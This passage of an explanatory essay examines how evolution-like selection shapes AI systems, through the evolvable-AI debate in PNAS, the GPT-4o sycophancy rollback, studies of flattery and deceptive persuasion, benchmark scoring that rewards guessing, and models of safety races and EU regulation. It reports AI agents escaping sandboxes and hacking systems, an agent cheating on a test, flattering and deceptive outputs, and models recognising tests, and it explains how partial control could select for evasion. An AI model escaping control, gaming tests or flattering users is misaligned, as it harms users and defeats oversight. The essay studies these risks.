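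This is a good argument against assuming that AI systems will have an animal's drives, but traits can still spread. Fitness, as defined earlier, is a property of a variant, and a variant can gain computing power even if each running copy lasts only seconds. Drexler accepts this and thinks that selection for pleasing people is itself dangerous. Social media algorithms held people's attention, as their makers selected them to do, and Drexler blames them for addiction and polarisation.

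### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute with a paper in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They call AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution "evolvable AI" and expect them to emerge soon. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. These scenarios correspond closely to domestication and going feral, respectively.

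Evolutionary methods that work like breeding are already common. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists several of the paper's examples, including Promptbreeder, which improves a model's instructions by varying them and keeping the best. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered core ideas of machine learning.

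The paper's example of the ecosystem kind is Tierra, a simulation that Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. Small programs copied themselves inside a computer and competed for memory and processing time. Ray set no goal for them. Parasites soon evolved that saved resources by leaving out the copying instructions and using their neighbours'. The hosts evolved resistance, then other programs began exploiting the parasites, and cheats invaded groups that cooperated. Tierra's programs were far simpler than a chatbot, so selfish behaviour in this sense takes very little intelligence. The rabies virus, which spreads by changing how mammals behave, is a biological example.

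Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers have bred cows for more milk and maize for bigger cobs, and neither trait helps the organism escape from the farm. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might help them escape human control. According to a figure caption in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, control over animals lasted because breeders selected traits that had no effect on it. Developers who select for general ability will also get the ability to evade control if the two go together, just as Price's prospector ended up with silver as well as gold.

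In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that greater ability brings no desire to escape, noting that programmers have selected chess computers for strength for decades without making them harder to switch off. But a chess program can only play chess, while an agent that writes code and manages servers has skills it could also use to copy itself. The example is therefore better evidence about motives than about opportunities.

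### Why partial control selects for escape

Incomplete attempts to stop an evolving population from reproducing give the greatest advantage to whatever evades them. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in this way, and the *PNAS* paper predicts that attempts to control evolvable AI will likewise select for systems that evade control.

A hypothetical example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an agent are running, and one in 10,000 has a quirk that helps it hide. Each sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 10% of those with the quirk. Copies with the quirk then make up about 0.9% of the population after one sweep, about 45% after two and nearly 99% after three. These shares don't depend on how much the agents multiply between sweeps, as long as both types multiply equally. If each sweep deleted only half of the ordinary copies, copies with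 the quirk would take 16 sweeps to become the majority.

A strict but imperfect measure can breed resistance faster than a lax one, but it also leaves far fewer survivors. Acting early helps because if only 1,000 copies exist, there is about a 90% chance that none has the quirk that confers resistance, and two sweeps in quick succession would probably delete them all.

The authors conclude that control of AI reproduction must be centralised and, in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, "absolute and complete". Among other measures, they want human approval before a system can deploy or host itself, and reviews of the add-ons and merged models that pass on traits. This would be a large change, since no central authority decides which of the models on Hugging Face people may copy.

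The paper also uses open models as an argument against Boudry and Friederich. It argues that selection is closer to ecology than to husbandry when models are easy to copy and thousands of hobbyists, customers and attackers each select for something different. A developer may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement and a criminal for skill at evading filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval farmers shaped their crops through many separate decisions, and dogs became more varied because their owners wanted different things. In his view, if criminals breed harmful AI, the harm comes from what those criminals want.

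Boudry seems right that this is not blind selection, but the outcome is harder to steer with many breeders. A single developer can decide to stop rewarding flattery, but a thousand separate buyers would need a way to coordinate.

### The exchange in *PNAS*

Boudry first responded in essays, including *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, May 2026). In July, *PNAS* printed a condensed version, *Domesticated, not feral*, with a reply from the three authors. Boudry agrees with them that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but thinks they exaggerate how close it is.

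The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of agents that rewrite their own code. The *PNAS* paper presents it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry considers it a breeding programme, because its agents produce offspring mainly by scoring well on two sets of coding problems that humans chose. Both descriptions are partly right. Humans did set the tests, but one of the machine's agents cheated on another human-set test, so a breeder who controls all the copying can still end up selecting for the wrong thing.

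In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. They also argue that breeding can fail even under human control, because people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and rare catastrophic failures may not show up in tests.

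Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders also judged by outward behaviour for thousands of years. But the two cases differ in scale. If a model does something terrible in one conversation out of a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching it, while a service that handles ten million conversations a day will produce about ten such failures daily. A dog with a hidden vicious streak endangers the people near it, but a model's flaw is present in every copy.

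Boudry also gives examples of harm caused by precaution. Opposition to nuclear power led to deaths from air pollution, and several countries suspended a COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots even though the disease caused far more of them. Boudry remains open to regulating AI, but wants policymakers to weigh the risks of AI against the benefits they would give up by restricting it.

The two sides also mean different things by deception. The reply predicts that AI systems will gain leverage over people by deceiving them, and eventually use it to copy themselves. Boudry insists that deception in the biological sense requires a deceiver whose future numbers depend on whether the deception succeeds. A moth's misleading wing pattern, for example, spreads because it works. In his view, a language model that writes something deceptive is continuing a story, and its future spread doesn't depend on whether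 anyone believes it.

Boudry's claim that successful deception does not help a model get copied seems too strong. If a model wins users or passes tests by misleading people, its developer is more likely to build the next version on it. Boudry makes a better argument elsewhere: developers retrain models when they catch them deceiving, so deception tends to reduce fitness. But this applies only to deception that developers detect.

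Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. According to The Brighter Side of News, the April paper had said that known agents were not capable of full self-replication. Both may be true, because an agent that can copy its files onto another machine still depends on people to keep that machine running.

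### Belyaev's foxes

The best-known experiment on domestication began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to breed tame foxes near Novosibirsk. Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the project from the start and later led it, described the method in *American Scientist* in 1999. The founders were 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Staff offered each young fox food while trying to stroke and handle it, and scored its reaction. They then bred the tamest, usually no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They kept human contact brief and did not train the foxes, so that any lasting change would be inherited.

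The friendliest foxes, which the researchers called the elite, whimpered for attention and licked people's hands, rather like dogs. They made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70–80% by the time of Trut's article. The institute also succeeded in breeding a separate line for aggression towards people. Ten AI generations, as Lo and Zhao define them, would take between two and a half and ten years.

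Some of the tame foxes had white patches, floppy ears or curly tails, as many domestic animals do. Belyaev and Trut concluded that selecting for tameness alone had produced these traits. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed this in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*. They traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the nineteenth century, and found evidence that spotted coats and friendly behaviour existed there long before the experiment began in 1959. Trut and colleagues defended the experiment in the same journal, arguing that the Canadian foxes were not comparable with the tame Siberian line.

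The dispute is much more about the foxes' ears and coats than their tameness, so the experiment still supports Boudry and Friederich's main point. Breeders who control all reproduction and select hard for friendliness can get it within a few decades. The foxes' Canadian history suggests that some of the useful variation existed before Belyaev started. AI developers may also start with useful variation, since a model trained on human writing can already imitate both kind and cruel characters.

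The floppy ears matter to the argument about intelligence because, if selecting for tameness did change the foxes' ears, breeders got something they had not selected for, which is what the *PNAS* paper warns about. If Lord and colleagues are right, the foxes are a weaker example of this. Either way, evidence from foxes cannot show whether intelligence and controllability go together in AI.

The foxes were also easy to test. They lived in cages, could not breed without the staff, and did not know that biting a glove would keep them from breeding. The staff measured how a fox reacted to a human hand, which was very nearly the trait they wanted. Buyers of AI usually have to rely on a proxy, such as a test score, and some models may detect that they are being tested.

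### Common ground and a possible test

Both camps consider blind selection among self-copying AI systems dangerous, and Boudry endorses the *PNAS* authors' proposal to ban the release of such systems into the wild. He thinks a release will probably happen at some point, by accident or through malice. The *PNAS* authors fear that evolvable AI could then replace or dominate humans. Boudry expects something more like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping to hunt down feral AI.

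Values that developers had trained into an AI system might survive its escape for a while, though selection would gradually remove any that slowed its spread. Feral dogs offer a comparison. A reader of Boudry's essay remarked that they still wag their tails and would rather lick people than bite them.

The two sides would need to agree on what to measure before they could decide whether open selection has begun. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to apply in governance. They propose that regulators assess the whole agentic system's capacity to evolve, not just that of the model inside it. Boudry's more specific standard for deception requires deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, pass the trait to their descendants, and spread with its help.

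A single escape would not meet that standard. Another reader raised the case of an agent system running on OpenAI models that broke out of a sandbox, a closed test environment, and hacked Hugging Face. This shows that AI systems can escape, but open selection would also require copies that persist, vary and leave descendants. Evidence of open selection would be a population of unauthorised agents whose later generations are harder to remove than earlier ones, although no one designed them to be. If self-copying agents circulated for years without becoming harder to remove, Boudry's comparison with computer viruses would look more plausible.

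The breeder camp could also turn out to be wrong even if humans keep control of every copy. Domestication would be failing if models became more deceptive with each release while developers were selecting against deception. Boudry cites evidence that newer models do better on alignment tests, but a model that had only become better at recognising tests would also score higher. A comparison between releases would therefore have to use behaviour that the models had no reason to think anyone was checking.

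## What users, customers and leaderboards favour

People select AI systems mostly through small decisions, such as rating an answer or renewing a subscription, which developers collect and act on.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In each update, the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

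The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Users' liking for agreement helped to shape the model in training and then helped it to replace the previous version. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its other tests also looked good, though none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update.

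OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday. On Sunday it changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. User feedback had helped to cause the model's sycophancy, but it was also among the signals OpenAI watched that weekend. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if users like the model in trials.

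When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and their protests led the company to restore the model for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT for another six months, then withdrew it in February 2026 despite further protests. The version users were defending did not include the April update, which had been gone for months, so their protests are better evidence of attachment to a familiar, warm model than of a taste for extreme flattery.

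### How people respond to flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often AI models flatter people and how the flattery affects those people. They gave 11 models a total of 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of people's conduct. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did.

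Some of this material came from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be at fault, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. When the models took a clear position on a harmful act, such as lying about when a document was sent, they endorsed it 47% of the time.

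Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that the forum had decided against them, and read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds talking to a chatbot about a real conflict of their own.

After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than people who had talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where flattery raised people's ratings of being in the right by 43% to 62% and lowered their willingness to make amends by 21% to 28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered.

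Yet participants in the live chat rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In one of the imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery swayed them just as much.

The results compare approval with condemnation, however. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, and gave the flattering chatbot the opposite instructions. A tactful chatbot that agreed with users when they were right might have earned better ratings than either. The researchers left out a neutral version because they found that readers often took neutral replies as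 approval.

Each participant also used only one version of the chatbot and never had to choose between two. The experiments suggest that the covariance between flattery and growth in the Price equation is positive, but they don't show how large it is, because a 13% higher rating for the likelihood of returning doesn't mean that the flattering chatbot would grow 13% faster.

### Competing for an audience

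AI systems also write for people who did not ask for their advice, such as a shop's customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over such audiences. Each model wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, or social media posts from news stories. It wrote two messages each time, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages.

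The table gives the results for a second method, in which the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests with the untrained one, on material that neither had seen. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
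|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one pitch for a watch case, a trained model made up a silicone material that wasn't in the product description. In a post about a bombing, it put the death toll at 80, when the article's figure was at least 78. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the election task and encouraged harmful behaviour more often on social media.

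The headline figures in the abstract sound more dramatic because they are relative. For instance, the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing means that the deceptive share of Llama's pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The abstract also pairs this figure with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from a different training run.

It isn't clear that the simulated customers were rewarding deception. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose by 0.32 percentage points, while its win rate rose by 5.93. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, these pitches would explain only about a twentieth of the gain, unless GPT-4o missed many others. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but hardly sold better. Training may have selected for deception along with a persuasive style, much as Price's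 prospector collected silver along with gold.

A seller could train out deception with little loss if it is only a side effect, but if deception wins customers, an honest seller will lose some of them to rivals. Qwen's social media posts are the most likely example of deception that increased engagement, since the rise in disinformation was large enough to account for up to two-fifths of the gain.

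El and Zou also tested one of the sales models, a trained Llama, on real people, who preferred its pitch to the untrained Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The participants judged only which pitch would make them more likely to buy. They never received the product, so they could not punish a seller whose pitch turned out to be false.

### Why test scores reward guessing

Developers compete for customers and for places on leaderboards, which usually rank models by the share of questions they answer correctly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that this scoring encourages models to state plausible falsehoods with confidence.

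Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess is worth 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" is worth zero. The model should therefore guess, however unsure it is. But if each wrong answer costs L points, a guess that has probability p of being right is worth

p − (1 − p)L

on average. This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, guessing pays only if the model is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%.

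Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Both know 60 of the answers and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first guesses whenever it doesn't know, so it can expect 68 correct answers and 32 wrong ones. The second says so when it doesn't know an answer, and gets 60 right and none wrong. Ordinary scoring, which counts only correct answers, puts the first model ahead by eight points. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the first model's expected score drops to 36, while the second still scores 60.

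On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

Such errors also come from learning to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained this way will invent some facts even if everything it reads is true. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, it can be expected to get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but developers have less reason to do this if it lowers the model's scores.

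Kalai and colleagues tested this incentive on four leading models, using 4,326 questions from SimpleQA. They added a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer trying to maximise accuracy would leave it out.

The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, with penalties equivalent to 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. With the rule stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining has no benefit, the safeguard picked the better of two answers. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

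### Have leaderboards changed?

An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reported the same of MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, four older tests that developers still widely quote. It adds that the damage is more direct if a benchmark is also used as training data, because the model then learns from a reward that counts an honest refusal as a failure.

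Leaderboards have changed mainly by replacing old tests and adding new ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, replaced three widely used benchmarks in its index in early 2026, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. The current version of the index includes none of the four older tests.

The company had already introduced a test that punishes guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines the score as

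100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions

so a model gains nothing by answering unless it is more than 50% sure. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer to a difficult question than a correct one.

This scoring rule changes which model comes first. In the late 2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54 against Fable's 46. Fable's two figures imply that it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, or roughly 70% of the questions it didn't get right. For another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, the latter share was only 4%. Argon was still not among the top three by net score, because the score also depends on how many questions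 a model answers correctly.

Models may be getting more honest about what they don't know. In April 2026 the lowest such rate that Artificial Analysis had measured was 17%. But before the later test the company removed the questions that had become too easy, so the two figures are not comparable, and they don't show that scoring caused the change.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's main ranking now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding false answers. With these weights, the honest imaginary model would add 11 points to its overall index score, 6 for accuracy and 5 for avoiding false answers. The model that always guesses would add only 6.8, all for accuracy.

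But another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a difficult exam on which a wrong answer scores the same as a blank. If both models knew as much there, guessing would add 0.8 points. A developer would therefore do best with a model that guessed on HLE-Diamond and admitted ignorance on AA-Omniscience, which the penalty was not meant to encourage.

### When customers reward honesty or restraint

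Businesses harmed by an AI system's mistakes have a reason to prefer honest systems. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, worked with Artificial Analysis on a test of 120 legal tasks. A single material falsehood reduces the score for a task to zero, even if the work meets every other criterion.

Zapier, whose software connects other companies' business apps, built a test of office work in simulated versions of products such as Gmail and Salesforce. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, an agent scores zero on a task if it breaks a guardrail, a condition that is true at the start and must stay true. For example, an agent that correctly updates a sales record still fails if it also changes a record it should have left alone. The test makes up 5% of the main index, which does not include Harvey's test.

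These tests are evidence of what companies want to measure, but not of what they buy. Neither shows a law firm paying more for an honest model or choosing one over a more capable model. Buyers also have reasons to want guesses in some kinds of work. Artificial Analysis points out that a model writing new software can usefully make an attempt that might fail, but that it should never make up facts. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but someone who asks when an event happened may have no way to check the answer.

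Consumers sometimes reward restraint too. At the end of February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. Claude then rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps, while some ChatGPT users publicly cancelled their subscriptions. This is evidence that a company's limits on how its AI is used can attract customers. But a chart position reflects a burst of downloads, and doesn't show how many of the new users stayed or how many downloaded Claude only because they had seen it in the news.

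The case was also unusually easy for consumers to judge. The refusal was public, unlike bad advice in a private chat, and switching apps took a few minutes.

### Consumers and mates

Tyler Cowen had asked for a formal model of selection among AIs. His March 2026 Marginal Revolution post, *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, compares buying an AI model with choosing a mate. Some women may prefer "cads", men who sleep around. A cad may treat the mother of his children badly, but her sons may take after him and have many children. Her genes then spread, so a preference for cads can survive even though it harms the women who have it.

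Cowen considers the selection pressures on AI fairly benign on the whole. A model "reproduces" if its customers are happy with it, because they buy the next version, influence other people's choices and help to pay for the infrastructure behind it. Cowen acknowledges that this rewards sycophancy as well as usefulness.

A woman's preference for cads can spread through her sons even if she regrets her choice, but a customer who regrets buying a model can switch to another, and the first model then loses a user. However, the customer first has to notice that something is wrong. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments became surer of themselves and less willing to make amends after using a flattering model, and they still liked it. Flattery can therefore spread even when it harms users, without anything like the inheritance that spreads a preference for cads.

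Consumer choice also protects only the consumer. In the disputes that Cheng and colleagues studied, the person waiting for an apology was not the one using the AI. In El and Zou's sales task, the AI system's customer is the seller, who may be happy with a model that makes up a product detail, such as a silicone watch case. The shopper who believes the pitch has no say in which model the seller buys.

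Cowen does worry about armies, which prize obedience and so will favour models that follow orders, including bad orders. He thinks the danger here comes from evil or badly mistaken people rather than the models' own tendencies, and that a large consumer market might be a relatively benevolent counterweight. But a seller or a political campaign can also be happy with a model that harms other people.

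The situation would be closer to the case of the cads if AI systems changed their users' tastes. If regular flattery made people less tolerant of criticism, flattering models and the demand for them would grow together. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a flattering model more, and were keener to return to it, after a single conversation. This fits the idea, but their experiments did not follow people over months of use.

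### What people choose and what they endorse

People who prefer a flattering chatbot may still value honesty over flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest. According to the preprint, they called it objective about as often as other participants called the critical chatbot objective. Many apparently wanted an honest opinion and believed they had received one.

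If so, showing people when a chatbot is flattering them might change what they choose. Cheng and colleagues suggest this in the preprint but did not test it. They compare it to losing trust in a confidant whose praise turns out to be insincere. They found that telling people an AI had written the advice did not change its influence, so a useful warning would probably have to be about the flattery itself.

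A developer could also ask for users' opinions later. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the April 2025 update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. By the time a user is asked again some months later, their business plan might have failed, although they may blame the economy instead of the chatbot that praised the plan. Asking later would do little to reveal the harm of flattery to someone who lost a friend after a quarrel and still believes that the friend was in the wrong.

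Developers may also release new versions before users realise that the old ones advised them badly. In the year before the sycophantic update, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, or about one every ten weeks. At that rate, a user who takes three months to recognise bad advice is judging a version that OpenAI has already replaced, and the new version may give the same kind of advice.

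## What laws, public purchasing and agreements between developers can change

Consumers mostly choose between finished products, but governments and rival companies can also change which ways of building them are profitable. Treating developers as the units under selection helps show this effect. The trait is a developer's way of working, such as taking or skipping safety precautions. It spreads when other developers copy those that are doing well, so a way of working can die out without any company going bankrupt.

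### A race between safe and unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) presents a model that several later ones build on. Two developers race to dominate a field of AI by completing a fixed number of steps. In each round they share a small amount of revenue in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one skips that expense and moves at a higher speed, s, but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its earnings. In each round there is also some chance that the unsafe developer is found out and earns nothing for that round.

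Developers can always act safely, always act unsafely, or start safely and then copy their rival's last move. They tend to imitate whoever earns more per round.

In one of the paper's examples, the race has 100 steps, the prize is 10,000, revenue is 4 per round and precautions cost 1 per round. Unsafe developers move at speed 1.5, face a 60% risk of disaster and are found out half the time. Two safe developers split the prize, which is worth 50 per round to each. Adding half the revenue and subtracting the cost of precautions gives each 51 per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, worth 150 per round, plus 1.2 in revenue. Because it loses everything if disaster strikes, it averages about 60.5 per round, compared with 51 if it had also been safe.

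| Average earnings per round | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 51.0 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe developer | 60.5 | 30.6 |

A developer earns more by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, yet two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones. When developers imitate more successful rivals, the unsafe approach therefore spreads and leaves everyone worse off. Starting safe and then copying the rival's last move doesn't help, because an unsafe rival gains half a step in the first round and keeps that lead to the end.

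When the prize dwarfs everything else, two conditions describe the outcome. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if

p > 1 − 1/s

but safety is the more likely of the two to spread only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. At a speed of 1.5, the thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger alone makes developers careful. Between the two thresholds, rules can help because developers drift towards a result that is worse for all of them. Below 33%, Han and colleagues conclude that enforcing safety would do harm by slowing useful innovation.

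That last conclusion depends on counting earnings per round, which treats finishing sooner as a gain in itself. Over the whole race in the example, two safe developers earn 5,100 each and two unsafe ones earn 5,100 × (1 − p), so safe developers do better at any risk p above zero. Welfare in the model also means the developers' average earnings, so the case for rules would be stronger if a disaster fell mainly on the public.

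The example also shows that detection alone can achieve very little. An unsafe developer that is exposed in every round loses all its revenue but still earns 60 against a safe rival, because it wins the prize. For safe development to become more likely to spread than unsafe development, the regulator would have to add a fine of more than 18 per round. Over 67 rounds, that comes to 1,200, or 12% of the prize.

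The results change if the prize is a long way off. In a race of a million steps, the revenue in each round matters more than the prize, so unsafe developers lose more by being found out, and safe developers usually prevail. The problem in the model is then the opposite one, that developers are too cautious about technology that carries little risk. To apply the model, a regulator would need to know how dangerous the technology is and how soon someone will win, and developers themselves disagree about both.

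AI development may also have no single winner. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that existing models of AI competition focus on winner-takes-all races, although open and commercial AI models may continue to coexist. If several developers can prosper, a careful one loses less by finishing second.

### How people behave in the race

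In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a version of the race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Players who chose unsafe development more often faced a greater risk of a setback if they won or tied, with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

People took plenty of risks even when the maximum was 90%, and there was no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices, but their rival's last move did. In the fullest analysis, an unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

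The researchers had not planned these last comparisons, and volunteers playing a few rounds of a game may behave differently from people running AI companies. But if developers also react more to each other than to danger, a rule that visibly binds all of them may work better than a heavier penalty on each.

### Who enforces the rules

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers who can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to share research, though doing so also slows them down. This can spread safe behaviour where it is needed, but it can also suppress fast development where the risk is low. Safe developers can avoid that problem by helping safe rivals go faster instead.

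Promises are another way around this problem. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who can agree to be safe, with punishment only for those who break the agreement. When the risk is low, developers who openly decline to promise do best. At intermediate risk, the most successful developers keep their promise, punish those who break theirs, and skip safety precautions when the other developer won't commit. Nobody has to estimate the risk. But if punishing a developer for breaking a promise slows both developers equally, some promise safety and then ignore it.

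A public regulator could do the punishing instead, but regulators have incentives too. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model users, developers and regulators together. Safe development pays if

u × x × z > c

where u is the penalty for unsafe development, x is the share of users who adopt AI, z is the share of regulators who enforce the rules and c is the cost of safety. If the penalty is three times the cost of safety and 80% of users adopt, at least 42% of regulators must do their job. In the basic model, none of them has a reason to. Enforcement costs money and brings in nothing, so cutting corners spreads among regulators and then among developers, however severe the penalty is on paper.

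Rewarding regulators for each violation they catch helps only partly, because they earn few rewards once most developers comply. A better remedy in the model is for users to check regulators' records and avoid AI overseen by lax ones. Regulators whose funding depends on people adopting AI then have a reason to enforce the rules even when there are no violations to catch.

Users can also check developers directly, but whether this makes AI safer depends on how easy checking is. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulates a case in which the penalty for unsafe AI is only a fifth of the cost of making it safe. When checking was easy, developers still became safe, because users stopped using products that let them down. When checking was harder, users grew complacent, developers exploited them, and the population cycled between safe and unsafe periods. When it was harder still,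 users eventually gave up on AI and developers stayed unsafe. News coverage can make checking easier, but *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) finds that it fails if the reporting is unreliable or costs users too much to follow.

### European law

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. A company with a global turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

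Three percent of turnover is a lot of money, but a developer that expects to dominate a new industry might regard it as a cost of doing business. Losing access to the European market is a different kind of threat, because it would take away part of what the developer hopes to dominate. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report, said that by December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

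A ban on a type of product is a blunter form of selection. An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Removing these apps is a form of culling, and it affects later generations only if developers of other image tools also make their tools refuse such requests, which the ban gives them a clear reason to do.

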